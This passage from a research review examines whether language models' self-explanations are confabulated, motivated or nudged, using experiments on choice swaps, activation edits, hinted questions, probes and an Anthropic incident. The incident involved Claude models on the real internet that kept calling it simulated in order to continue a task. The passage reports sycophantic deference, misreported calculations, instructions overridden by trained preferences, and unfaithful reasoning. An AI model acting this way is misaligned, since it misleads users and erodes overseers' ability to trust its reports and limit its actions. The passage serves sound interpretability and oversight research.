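Only 42 of the 182 explanations (23%) drew on the response that Wu had swapped in. Another 69 fitted the worker's original choice, and 71 were too vague to assign to either ("Good response. I like it"). Wu takes the 69 as a sign that workers partly remembered their choice, though workers who wrote a reason without rereading the page would have produced the same result. As with the swapped pension funds, people missed a swap much more often than they defended it.

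Some workers may also have noticed the swaps and said nothing. Nine who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation in the final questionnaire. And the workers may not have cared much which response won, since they agreed with the dataset's existing ratings only 56.1% of the time.

Wu then tested fifteen models on 200 pairs of responses. Each model picked a response and explained why. In the next message, the experimenter calmly wrote as if the model had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models went along with this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33% of the time. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 had chosen response B and called response A unhelpful and repetitive. When the experimenter wrote as if it had chosen A, it praised A as focused and clear and complained that B introduced a confusing tangent.

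A model generates each reply from the text of the conversation, so it could catch the error by looking back at what it had written. Wu therefore ran a version in which the model's first reply gave its choice without reasons. Acceptance of the false statement rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every error, and one showed the opposite pattern. Wu concludes that some models compare the false statement with their earlier reasoning, while others reread the two responses.

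DeepSeek-R1 still had access to its original choice, so it had enough information to object. About half the time, it instead accepted a choice it had never made. As with the swapped photographs, any reasons it gave for that choice could not have produced its original choice.

Models were more likely to accept the false statement when their original preference was weak, which Wu defined as disagreeing with the human raters. This resembles the brain-recording study, in which people relied more on false feedback when the signal from their own decision was faint. The resemblance is loose because disagreement with raters is a poor measure of how strongly a model favoured its choice.

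Social pressure had a very different effect. In another condition, the experimenter correctly stated the model's choice but said the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The median acceptance rate was 91.4% across thirteen models (a coding error had spoiled this condition for the other two). Many of these models had almost always corrected the calm misstatement, so they could identify their own choice but abandoned it when the experimenter disagreed.

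A model can give in to pressure and change its answer without misreporting what it first chose, so giving in is not confabulation. But it makes the results of the calm condition harder to interpret. A model that accepts a false account of its choice may have missed the mistake, or it may have noticed and gone along with the user. Most models had low acceptance rates, which suggests that a calm misstatement doesn't usually trigger this kind of deference. For the models with higher rates, the experiment can't show whether they missed the mistake or deferred to the user.

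### An invented mistake by the user

*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) describes a closer counterpart to the split-brain experiments. Ou edited the internal activity of six reasoning models so that each behaved as if it had received a different request from the one in the prompt. A model asked for a haiku about quarks might write one about antibiotics and, when asked to quote its instructions, say that the user had wanted one about antibiotics.

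Reminders of the true topic rarely changed what the models wrote about, but they changed some of the explanations. In one small model, 29% of the chains of thought that followed a warning contained an invented story about the user. In one such story, the user first asked about quarks and then corrected the request to antibiotics. The other 71% kept to the wrong topic without inventing a story. The stories appeared in 8% of cases when the warning was a vague remark that something was off, and in 46% when it named the true topic.

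These stories resemble P.S.'s remark about the chicken shed. The edited model had one topic in its prompt and another in its internal activity, with no sign that it could detect the edit. Saying that the user had changed their mind was a sensible way to reconcile the two. Ou suggests that training models to be helpful may shape the style of these stories, since the stories are charitable to the user and sound like something a good assistant would write.

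### Reports that follow the wording

If a model describes itself by writing what would sound reasonable, its descriptions should change with the surrounding words even when its situation stays the same. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested this on GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, each time for a new reason. With every action, they had to describe their state and rate their distress from 1 to 7.

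The models could use a tool that supposedly reset their internal processing to a neutral baseline but had no effect on the task. After they used it, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" (5) to "cautiously optimistic" (3). A tool that only checked the system's status had a smaller effect in all four models. Szeider traced most of the difference to the reset tool's description, and found that telling the models to ignore such language did not suppress the effect in two of the four.

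These were reports about the models' states, so they bear only indirectly on the reasons models give for answers. Szeider also leaves open the possibility that the wording changed some real internal state and that the ratings were faithful to it. Similarly, a person who takes a sugar pill may correctly report feeling calmer. Still, a reviewer who read the ratings as a sign of progress on the task would have been wrong every time, because no model completed it.

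A model can also give a good explanation of a bad judgment. In Lee's *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal one. When the models saw the answers without any background, DeepSeek V4 made the fewest correct matches (23%, no better than guessing) but had the highest average confidence (88%). Yet after Lee revealed the ages and asked for an explanation, DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 replies.

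The model may well have relied on a stereotype, but its diagnosis is weak evidence that it had access to its own reasoning, because anyone who learned that a teenager had written the formal answer could have said the same. The diagnosis didn't improve the model's other guesses, which is unsurprising because it made them in separate conversations. Lee used only three texts, so the study provides little evidence about how common the pattern is.

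Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, studied models adjusting the settings of a compiler, the software that turns source code into a program a computer can run. The models often chose settings that worked but gave coherent, incorrect explanations of why they worked. These explanations were about the compiler, not the models' own choices, but they are another reason not to treat coherence as a sign that an explanation is correct.

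### Small models, text lookup and the goal of defending an answer

Much of this evidence comes from small or altered models. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a lightweight model, released in October 2024. Ou's models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Users don't edit a model's internal activity in ordinary conversations, as some of these experiments did. Szeider and Lee tested larger and newer models, but looked only at the text those models wrote. Only the addition example compares a model's explanation of itself with a traced calculation in an unaltered model.

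Ou's edit shows that a model can invent a believable story when it lacks the real cause, much as P.S. did after surgery, but not how often this happens without an edit. Barez and colleagues describe mixed evidence on whether larger models explain themselves better, with some findings that they give more faithful explanations and others that they hide biases more effectively. They also report that attempts to train models to explain themselves faithfully have had only partial success, and that the models often went back to plausible but false explanations on harder problems.

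Another objection is that most of Wu's models corrected the experimenter rather than confabulating. But a model can do this by looking up its earlier choice, which doesn't reveal what caused that choice. The human workers had no such record to check, so their 91% and the models' 1.5% don't measure the same ability. By the same reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's failures may show only that it attended too little to a bare label. Wu's experiment is better evidence about how models reconstruct a choice than about whether they have introspective access, which other experiments test more directly.

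The account also fits some explanations better than others. Claude described its addition only after it had answered, whereas a chain of thought may help to produce the answer. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that models may need to write out the steps to solve hard problems, and in those cases the writing is part of the process it describes. Confabulation is more plausible when the question is easy or the model committed to its answer early. Even on a hard question, though, the model may have no access to what led it to write one step instead of another.

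The models Ou edited treated the false topic as a fact about their task, and there is no sign that they preferred it to the real one. The most difficult objection to this reading is that defending an answer is already a goal. Ou describes the edited models as defending a belief, and the edit did keep steering their reasoning back to one topic, which comes close to the definition of a represented goal. But the altered state represented what the user had asked, and a model normally tries to follow the user's request whatever the topic is. Ou also found the same pattern with all eight topics.

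Wu's results are also hard to explain as the model protecting its own answer, because a model that accepted the false statement argued for the response it had rejected. It may have had a more general goal, such as agreeing with the user or keeping the conversation consistent. But like a shopper's wish to seem sensible, that goal would not have determined in advance which response the model favoured. The addition example can be explained without even a general goal, because there was no rival answer to argue against. It would be different if the model had started with an answer and chosen its steps to reach it, as Lindsey and colleagues found it did when they gave the same model a hint on a harder problem.

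## The case that models engage in motivated reasoning

People also choose arguments to reach an answer they already have in mind, and psychologists have studied this process for decades. The psychological theory is more specific than the everyday idea that people believe what they want to believe, so it gives researchers something to look for in a model.

### How people argue toward a conclusion they want

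Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished between accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, and directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Kunda argued that both kinds of goal affect which memories, beliefs and rules of inference people use. People with an accuracy goal use the ones that seem most appropriate, while people with a directional goal use the ones that seem most likely to give the answer they want.

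According to Kunda, people with a directional goal try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed. This gives them an "illusion of objectivity". They don't notice that they have searched only part of their memory, or that with a different goal they might have argued for the opposite conclusion.

Kunda and two colleagues tested this by persuading some people that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was. People who thought introversion was desirable recalled more introverted episodes from their own lives, and in another study, people with the same belief recalled such episodes faster. But their memories limited how much they could change their view of themselves. Extraverts persuaded that introversion was desirable saw themselves as less extraverted than they otherwise would have, but still much more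 extraverted than introverts saw themselves.

In 1992, the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed that people also examine unwelcome evidence more critically. In two of their experiments, participants took what they thought was a medical test. Those who got bad news took longer to decide that the test was complete and were more likely to repeat it. They also rated it as less accurate and thought of more things that might have distorted the result.

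If a model engages in motivated reasoning, it should have a target conclusion before it produces an argument, and changing the target should change the argument even when the question stays the same. The model should hold evidence against the target to a stricter standard than evidence for it. The bias should also be weaker when a respectable case for the target is hard to make. A model could do all this without feeling anything. Kunda defined motivation as a wish, desire or preference about the outcome of reasoning, but deliberately left open how the mind represents it.

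Kunda was partly answering critics who argued in the 1970s that every supposed case of motivated reasoning could be explained without motives. The critics said people might reach flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible. The same objection applies to much of the evidence from models.

### Working backwards from a user's answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have found the cosine of 23,423 with a calculator, but it seems to have guessed. Lindsey and colleagues also gave it a version in which the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the cosine had to be about 0.8 to give the user's answer.

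The researchers traced the model's internal steps and found that it had worked backwards to get 0.8. It divided the user's suggested answer, 4, by the 5 it was about to multiply by, then presented the result as the cosine, which is actually about 0.755. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the model's chain of thought consistently ended at the new one.

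By contrast, on an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model actually worked out that the square root of 64 is 8. It kept doing so whatever answer the user suggested, despite some second-guessing.

Lindsey and colleagues call the calculator reply "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speaking without regard for the truth. They call the reply built around the user's answer motivated reasoning. The model invented a cosine in both replies, but only in the second did it have a particular number to reach. The calculator reply is closer to confabulation because any believable number would have worked.

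The backwards calculation fits Kunda's theory well. The model started from a target, a different target led to a different argument, and the result looked like an ordinary calculation. The model's representation of the user's 4 also meets the definition of a represented goal, at least in a thin sense, because it stood for a conclusion and steered the reasoning toward that conclusion.

However, the researchers' method couldn't show why the model used the user's answer. The model may tend to agree with users, or it may have learned that numbers in a prompt are usually helpful. It could be reasonable to infer the cosine from the answer of someone who has done the calculation, provided one says so. But the model presented its inference as an independent calculation, so a user who wanted their work checked would have learned nothing. Lindsey and colleagues also acknowledge that the example was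 somewhat artificial and that they had a clear idea of what they might find.

### Training a preference and then forbidding it

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, to have a preference and then instructed it to do the opposite. They used two sets of nearly 300 questions. In one set, the model recommended either a guaranteed, middling outcome or a risky option that could turn out better or worse. In the other, it recommended either an immediate reward or a larger one later.

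For each training question, the model wrote 16 replies, each with reasoning followed by an answer. A reply scored 1 if it recommended the option the researchers wanted and 0 if it didn't, with a small penalty for the wrong format. The researchers trained the model on the best and worst replies and repeated the process ten times. Separate copies of the model each learned one preference: safety, risk, immediate rewards or later rewards. Because the score depended on the recommendation, the training did not directly reward biased arguments.

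Howe and Carroll then added to the prompt a list of principles that called for the opposite choice. For example, a copy trained to recommend immediate rewards was now told to favour later ones. As training progressed, the copies followed the principles less and increasingly argued that the principles supported the choice they had learned to make. In one reply, the model chose the immediate reward, misread a principle about helpfulness and played down another about creating value, on the grounds that "I may not even need it in a year".

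To measure the change, Howe and Carroll had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate each piece of reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The rater saw the principles, the question and the reasoning, along with a description of warning signs such as logical jumps and vague statements. Its ratings rose over training. As a check, one of them rated 50 examples on the same scale. The two ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point of each other in 46. In one case, one rating was 1 and the other was 5.

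Copies trained to prefer safety found ways around instructions to take risks, and copies trained to prefer risk did the same with instructions to be safe. A general tendency toward caution in the original model, or something about the questions, therefore can't explain the bias. Kunda's theory likewise allows the same reasoner to justify opposite conclusions when the goal changes.

The prompt may have encouraged this behaviour, because it asked the model to say which answer it thought was right before going through the principles, and anyone who answers first is likely to defend that answer afterwards. Howe and Carroll reply that the model could already see the principles when it chose its initial answer. They also tried just telling the model to follow the principles. It complied more often, but in most settings compliance still fell over training and motivated reasoning usually rose, though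 less smoothly. This version is better evidence of motivated reasoning because the model didn't have to state an answer before considering the principles.

Howe and Carroll also argue that a chain of thought can be a faithful record of motivated reasoning. Suppose the manager who favours a candidate from his old school reads her thin CV generously and decides that her two years in sales count for a lot. If he later says that her sales experience persuaded him, he is accurately reporting a step in his reasoning, even though he would have given the same experience less weight in her rival's CV. A model's chain of thought would be faithful in the same way if the model really did discount the principle about long-term value, wrote that it had done so and chose the immediate reward as a result.

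An explanation can therefore be faithful without being fair. A model could also write a careful, balanced argument that had nothing to do with how it reached its answer. For a reviewer, biased reasoning can be worse than none. A small reviewing model sometimes spotted a violation from the answer alone but approved the answer after reading the reasoning.

The experiment shows that training pressure can produce reasoning that looks motivated, but Howe and Carroll did not examine the model's internal activity. The trained copies may have represented a goal, such as recommending the immediate reward, or they may have learned a habit of recommending it and writing whatever made the recommendation sound acceptable. The copies also couldn't see their training history, so one that had to explain a trained habit in terms of the principles could have confabulated the source of its preference while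 also arguing for it in a biased way.

The researchers used one small model and ran each experiment once. They point out that leading developers are unlikely to train a model entirely on examples that conflict with its later instructions. They don't know whether a small proportion of such examples would have a similar effect.

### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

If a conclusion steers a chain of thought, researchers may be able to detect that conclusion before the model writes anything. Two teams tried this with probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. Mirtaheri and Belkin used questions with hints, and Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used questions without them. Both teams measured how often a probe scored a case of the kind it was meant to detect higher than a case of the other kind,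 so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

Mirtaheri and Belkin tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, science, algebra and common sense. They hinted at an answer by citing an expert's opinion, hiding a tag in the formatting, or inserting the answer into the conversation as if the model had already given it. Just before the model began its chain of thought, probes predicted whether it would switch to the hinted answer. The probes scored between 65% and 82%.

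A model's answer can match a hint because of the hint or because the model would have given that answer anyway. A probe applied before the reasoning distinguished these cases about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, did after reading the whole chain of thought. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, although by a smaller margin for the Llama model. For the expert and formatting hints, the researchers had removed chains of thought that mentioned the hint, so the probes were detecting something the text didn't openly state.

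Cox and colleagues tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a statement about sport was plausible and whether a conclusion followed from some premises. A probe used the model's activity right after the words "Let's think step by step" to predict the model's final answer. The probe scored about 99% or higher on anachronisms and social judgments, and 81% to 96% on sport.

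For logical deduction, the scores fell to between 69% and 88%. Writing out the reasoning also improved accuracy most on this task, so the models were probably working out many of these answers as they wrote. Except on anachronisms, the probes also did considerably worse on GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained specifically to reason at length. Early commitment therefore seems common when a small model faces an easy question, but there is much less evidence of it when the model needs its chain of thought.

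Cox and colleagues' probes predicted which answer a model would give, which is direct evidence of early commitment, while Mirtaheri and Belkin's predicted whether a hint would change the answer. A probe could predict that change by detecting that the model was unsure about the question and therefore easy to sway, even if the model had not yet settled on the hinted answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin say they don't yet know which features their probes rely on, or whether those features cause the switch.

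Mirtaheri and Belkin also tested whether a probe could identify which option the hint favoured at different points in the chain of thought. In one model, on general-knowledge questions with an expert's hint, the probe was 99% accurate at the start. Its accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected by chance in the middle, then rose to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. This counts slightly against the idea that a target guides every step, but doesn't rule it out, because the model can still draw on the prompt at points where the probe can't detect the hint.

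### One pattern with two names

Cox and colleagues also tested whether the activity their probes detected affected the answer. While a model wrote its reasoning, they pushed its internal activity toward "yes" or "no". This changed the answer much more often than pushes of the same size in unrelated directions, although it had almost no effect on GPT-OSS 20B.

The altered models often made false claims that supported their new answers. For example, one model was asked whether it was plausible that Lionel Messi had shot a free throw. Without interference, it correctly answered no. When the researchers pushed it toward "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that this was plausible.

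Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, meaning that a chain of thought contains a false premise but its conclusion follows from its premises. In other cases, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then wrote that this was implausible. GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model, sorted the altered chains. In a random sample of 200, it labelled 47 as confabulation, 40 as having true premises but an unsupported conclusion, and 108 as having both faults. It wrongly judged the remaining five to be sound.

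In the cases that Cox and colleagues call confabulation, the models seem to do what Kunda described, selecting or inventing facts to make a fixed conclusion look reasonable. The lime example fits Kunda's theory much less well, because someone trying to persuade a neutral observer wouldn't state a premise that refutes their own conclusion. The researchers also kept pushing the model while it wrote its final answer, so in cases like this they may have changed the answer directly without affecting the argument.

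Mirtaheri and Belkin count a switch to the hinted option as motivated without checking whether the model wanted that conclusion or represented it as a goal. Cox and colleagues call an argument "confabulation" when its conclusion follows from a false premise, without checking whether the model had introspective access to the cause of its answer.

As psychologists use the terms, the two labels could almost be swapped. Something inside the altered model pushed it toward "yes", and it invented a fact to support that answer, which sounds like motivated reasoning. A model that adopts an expert's answer without mentioning it may be unable to detect the expert's influence, which sounds like confabulation. The choice of label in these papers is therefore not evidence for either account.

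### Models that explained away the evidence

The models in these experiments were fairly small, and the researchers had trained or altered some of them to produce the effect. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined similar reasoning in much more capable Claude models, including commercial ones. The instructions for a set of cybersecurity tests described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. In two of the incidents, the models mostly kept describing their surroundings as simulated.

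In July, Anthropic had said that the models seemed to believe this, based on statements in their chains of thought. In September, it acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' statements. It now judged that their reasoning was biased, meaning that they interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified continuing the task.

To test this, Anthropic took the results that one model, Claude Mythos 5, had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognized such a sign in only about 1% of its steps. It treated the results as part of the simulation in 72% of steps and didn't address whether the system was real in the other 27%.

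The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Anthropic asked the fresh copies directly whether each result looked real, while Mythos 5 had to raise the question itself. A fairer comparison comes from an internal research model that spent part of its run investigating whether the internet was real. It interpreted 31% of the evidence from this period as pointing to a real system, while a separate copy that saw the same evidence out of context interpreted 66% that way.

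The critics Kunda was answering could have explained this disagreement without appealing to a motive. The instructions said the environment was simulated, and it is reasonable to interpret ambiguous evidence in light of what one has been told. The fresh copies didn't have that background, so they may have disagreed because of different prior beliefs rather than different goals.

Some of Anthropic's other tests are harder to explain in this way. At one point in the run, Mythos 5 said the target might be real in about 11% of its replies, and in about 88% when the signs of a real system were clearer. But it was about as likely to continue in both cases, so its stated belief that the environment was simulated may have had little to do with its decision. Telling the model plainly that the system was real did mostly stop it from continuing.

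When Anthropic questioned the internal research model about its reasoning, the model admitted at least some bias in every reply. In one, it said it had set an impossibly high standard for evidence that the environment was real while accepting evidence of a simulation at face value. Ditto and Lopez found the same double standard in people who received bad medical news. But Anthropic had already described the bias in its question, so the model may have been agreeing with the questioner. It could also have found the double standard by rereading its earlier reasoning, as any outsider could.

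Anthropic suggests that the models may also have continued partly because they had already started. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the limits of the task was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. A model could continue for this reason without trying to defend a conclusion. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. It also found that milder forms of biased reasoning did not become more common during training, which suggests that training did not directly reward them.

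### Anchoring, model raters and early commitment

A hint could make a model switch answers through anchoring, in which a number or option that someone has just seen pulls their judgment toward it. Mirtaheri and Belkin tell GPT-5-nano in their instructions that the answer inserted into the conversation "anchors" the model. Anchoring doesn't require a goal, so if it accounts for the switches, "motivated reasoning" is the wrong name for them.

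Kunda considered a similar objection to experiments in which people endorsed something they disagreed with, such as a law limiting free speech, and then became less opposed to it. The objection was that the extreme statement might have acted as an anchor. Kunda replied that people's attitudes didn't shift when they had little choice about making the statement, even though the anchor would have been the same. Researchers could run a similar test on models by mentioning the same option in a way that gives the model no reason to choose it.

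Mirtaheri and Belkin's results provide a rough version of this comparison. The inserted answer produced the most switches and the formatting tag the fewest. Every hint named one of the options, so seeing an option named doesn't explain the whole effect. But an expert's opinion is also better evidence than a formatting tag, so a model could follow it without having a goal.

The models also followed hints least often on algebra questions and most often on common-sense ones. Kunda's theory predicts this, because a wrong answer is harder to justify plausibly in algebra. But a model that was less sure of its common-sense answers would also switch more often on those questions, with or without motivated reasoning.

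Anchoring doesn't explain the backwards calculation well. It should have pulled Claude toward the 4 in the prompt, but Claude wrote 0.8, which it could get from the user's answer only by working out what the previous step had to be. The cosine example is therefore stronger evidence for motivated reasoning than the switched answers, even though it is a single case.

Another weakness is that these studies used models as raters. The person who checked Howe and Carroll's ratings was one of the researchers and saw examples from only one training setting, at one stage of training. Cox and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini against itself and found that it gave the same label 81.5% of the time, which shows that it was fairly consistent, but not that its labels were accurate. Anthropic also relied heavily on model graders and advises more caution about its individual percentages than about its comparisons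 between conditions.

Even an accurate rater can judge only whether an argument is strained, not why, and a small model might write strained arguments because it reasons badly. Poor reasoning doesn't fully explain Howe and Carroll's results, though. The same model's reasoning was more genuine early in training, and as it became more strained, it increasingly supported whichever option the training had favoured. Poor reasoning alone should produce mistakes in both directions.

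The objection to early commitment is more serious, because a model can have an answer in mind without aiming at it. A teacher who writes out the solution to a familiar sum knows the answer in advance, but isn't biased toward it. Cox and colleagues point out that a model has little to gain from recomputing an answer it is already confident in. It may even do better to ignore a mistake in its reasoning and keep its original answer. Ignoring the mistake would be efficient when that answer was right, but would produce bad arguments when it was wrong.

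Two other findings support the objection. In two of Mirtaheri and Belkin's models, a probe applied at the end of the reasoning could usually identify the hinted option even when the model had rejected it, so a model can represent an option without aiming for it. Cox and colleagues replaced some chains of thought with misleading ones that pointed to the opposite answer. On questions about anachronisms, the models then changed their answers 52% to 78% of the time, although probes could predict their original answers almost perfectly. If the models had been reasoning to defend those answers, they should have changed them less often.

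Cox and colleagues themselves doubt that the models represent a distinct "pre-committed answer". The probes may instead detect general concepts such as "implausible" or "impossible", from which an observer can work out the answer. That would allow a simpler explanation of the Messi example. Pushing the model toward "yes" may have made it represent the free-throw sentence as plausible. The model could then have inferred that Messi was probably a basketball player, without trying to defend an answer.

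## The case that reasoning is biased at each step

According to the nudged-reasoning account, a model given an ordinary hint is really reasoning, but with a bias, much as in the Messi example. A model that sees a professor's opinion still works through the question, but at many points the hint makes the model slightly more likely to recall a fact that favours the professor's answer, or to leave a weak argument for it uncorrected.

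### Why a model would leave out the hint

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* asks why a model mentions anything at all, whereas most discussions of unfaithfulness look for what stops a model from mentioning the hint. Training rewarded correct answers, so a chain of thought should mostly contain text that helps the model reach them. Some of that text records intermediate results, like the 13 cm in the triangle problem. Writing down a remembered fact makes it easier to combine with the rest of the problem, and restating the main points of a long prompt keeps them prominent. Models also reread doubtful steps and correct them, often after writing "Wait".

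Writing down a hint seldom helps with any of this. The professor's opinion is not an intermediate result or a fact about mound builders, and a model can probably still use it a few hundred words later without repeating it. According to the post, the model is still likely to mention the opinion sometimes, such as when it summarizes the prompt or reconsiders its answer because the professor chose a different one. Otherwise, mentioning the opinion serves no purpose, so the model leaves it out.

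The post allows that training may also teach omission directly, for example if developers penalize replies that admit to relying on stereotypes. A commenter objected that models generally write what sounds plausible, which in unfaithful cases is not the text most likely to help. This is a fair criticism. The argument explains why a model leaves out the hint, but not why it then writes persuasive remarks in favour of a wrong answer.

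### Moving part of a chain into a clean prompt

Three of the post's four authors tested the account further in a later paper, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at a wrong answer, running each version 100 times. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they chose one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

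They then copied the first sentence of the chain into a prompt that contained the question but no hint, and had the model continue from there 100 times. They did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. The model could no longer see the professor's opinion, so any extra tendency to give the professor's answer had to come from the copied text. For example, if the model gives the wrong answer 10% of the time with nothing copied and 30% of the time with the first 8 sentences copied, those sentences have added 20 percentage points.

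The tendency usually grew gradually as the researchers copied more of the chain, with no jump at any one sentence. The model also didn't immediately reject the copied reasoning, which it might have done if the hint had produced glaring errors. Macar and colleagues concede that this is partly reasoning after the fact, since the hinted answer encouraged arguments for it, but they think it is better described as a genuine, biased reasoning process.

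### How small shifts add up

To see what the post's suggested rise from 5% to 10% could do, imagine a chain with 20 points at which the model might write a sentence favouring the hinted answer. Suppose that each point is independent of the others, and that the model gives the hinted answer if it writes at least three of these sentences. If p is the chance at each point, the chance of the hinted answer is

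1 − [(1 − p)²⁰ + 20p(1 − p)¹⁹ + 190p²(1 − p)¹⁸].

This comes to about 7.5% when p is 5% and about 32% when p is 10%, so doubling the small chance at each point makes the hinted answer more than four times as likely.

The same example shows why copied text keeps its effect. Suppose the first ten points of a hinted chain produced two sentences favouring the hinted answer. A model that continues the chain without the hint needs only one more such sentence from the remaining ten points, and its chance of writing at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

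A reader would struggle to spot the bias, because even without a hint, about 26% of these imaginary chains would contain two or more sentences favouring the wrong answer. In informal tests described in the post, more capable models often agreed with the flawed reasoning in hinted chains, although they could easily answer the same questions on their own. A simple word-counting classifier did somewhat better, telling hinted chains from unhinted ones with 65% to 75% accuracy. Hinted chains contained fewer words like "maybe" and "alternatively".

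The steps in a real chain of reasoning are not independent. One remark in favour of the Hohokam may make another more likely, which would strengthen the bias. But a model that checks its work may cancel some of the bias.

Macar and colleagues also looked for small shifts in résumé screening, where nobody suggests an answer. They gave Qwen3-8B eight résumés for an IT job, changing only the name on each, and asked whether to interview the candidate. They generated 500 chains of thought for each version, grouped similar sentences, and measured how the chance of an interview changed after each kind of sentence. Remarks that a candidate's previous role was more senior, for instance, made an interview less likely.

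Sentences that helped a candidate tended to appear more often when the name suggested a Black woman than when it suggested a white man, though the correlation was weak (0.25). On average, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision. That estimate comes from a statistical model that found a significant result for only five of the eight résumés. Still, it fits the idea that an unmentioned influence can affect a decision largely through ordinary-looking remarks.

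### When the bias enters the chain

The gradual rise in the copying experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. If a chain ends with the answer B, copying enough of it will make a model answer B, whether or not a hint produced the chain. A natural control is to copy chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint.

In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) repeated the experiment with medical questions and the same model, but they acknowledge that they lacked this comparison. They did compare fabricated clinical claims that supported a wrong answer with sentences that simply asserted that the wrong answer was correct. For each kind of misleading sentence, they took 20 reasoning chains that had reached the wrong answer without mentioning the added sentence.

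With the fabricated claim, the chance of the wrong answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the copied chain, compared with 72% of the way through with the bare assertion. This may be because the model can use a false fact as a premise from the start, while a bare assertion gives it nothing to reason from. The professor's hint is also a bare assertion, so the late rise counts somewhat against the idea of steady pressure throughout. Linzmayer and Elhadad note that the late rise may partly reflect the usual tendency to settle on an answer late.

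A hint can also make a model settle on its answer almost immediately. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a small model 50 maths problems with and without the correct answer in the prompt. They interrupted each chain of thought at regular intervals and made the model answer at that point. The model typically settled on its eventual answer 73% of the way through its reasoning without the hint, and 3% of the way through with it.

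Unlike Macar and colleagues, Shen and colleagues left the hint in the prompt when they interrupted the model, so it could copy the answer at any point. Their result doesn't show whether the written steps would have led to that answer without the hint. When a prompt contains the solution to a sum, a model can reach it without a series of small biases in its reasoning.

### Which models change their answers while reasoning

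How much a chain of thought contributes also depends on the model's training. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of eight models before and after they wrote out their reasoning. The questions mostly tested common sense and analytical skills, where a chain of thought often helps little.

Distilled models, which are trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, changed their initial answer in 65% of cases. The rate was 25% for instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions using examples and human feedback, and 24% for models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. When the reinforcement-trained models changed their answer, they were more likely than instruction-tuned models to end up with the right one.

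A model can consider alternatives and still keep its first answer, so Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tracked the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step. For instruction-tuned models, this probability barely changed on most tasks, although it changed more on difficult science questions. For distilled models, it rose, often sharply and near the end of the reasoning.

They then looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. In some distilled models, the probability of the hinted answer rose during the chain of thought even when the chain never mentioned the hint. The written steps seem to have guided these models toward an answer while leaving out an important reason for it. In the models trained to reason at length, the hinted answer was usually likely from the start and stayed likely, even when the chain acknowledged the hint.

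These results limit how far we can generalize from the copying experiments, because both used a distilled model, the kind that depends most on its chain of thought. Models trained directly to reason looked more like they had committed to an answer early, at least on these questions.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that unfaithful chains were more common on questions where the model had a weak initial belief about the answer. When the initial belief was strong, the model usually gave the same answer with or without a chain. The nudged-reasoning account predicts this, because a small push matters most when the model is undecided. The finding also suggests that failing to mention an influence and settling on an answer in advance are often separate problems.

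### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava argue that it may be harsh to call a chain of thought unfaithful for leaving out the hint if the chain helped to produce the answer. To support this, they applied two other measures of faithfulness to chains that had failed the hint test. One was the three-dots check. For the other, they trained the model to forget individual steps, then checked whether the answer it gave without a chain changed.

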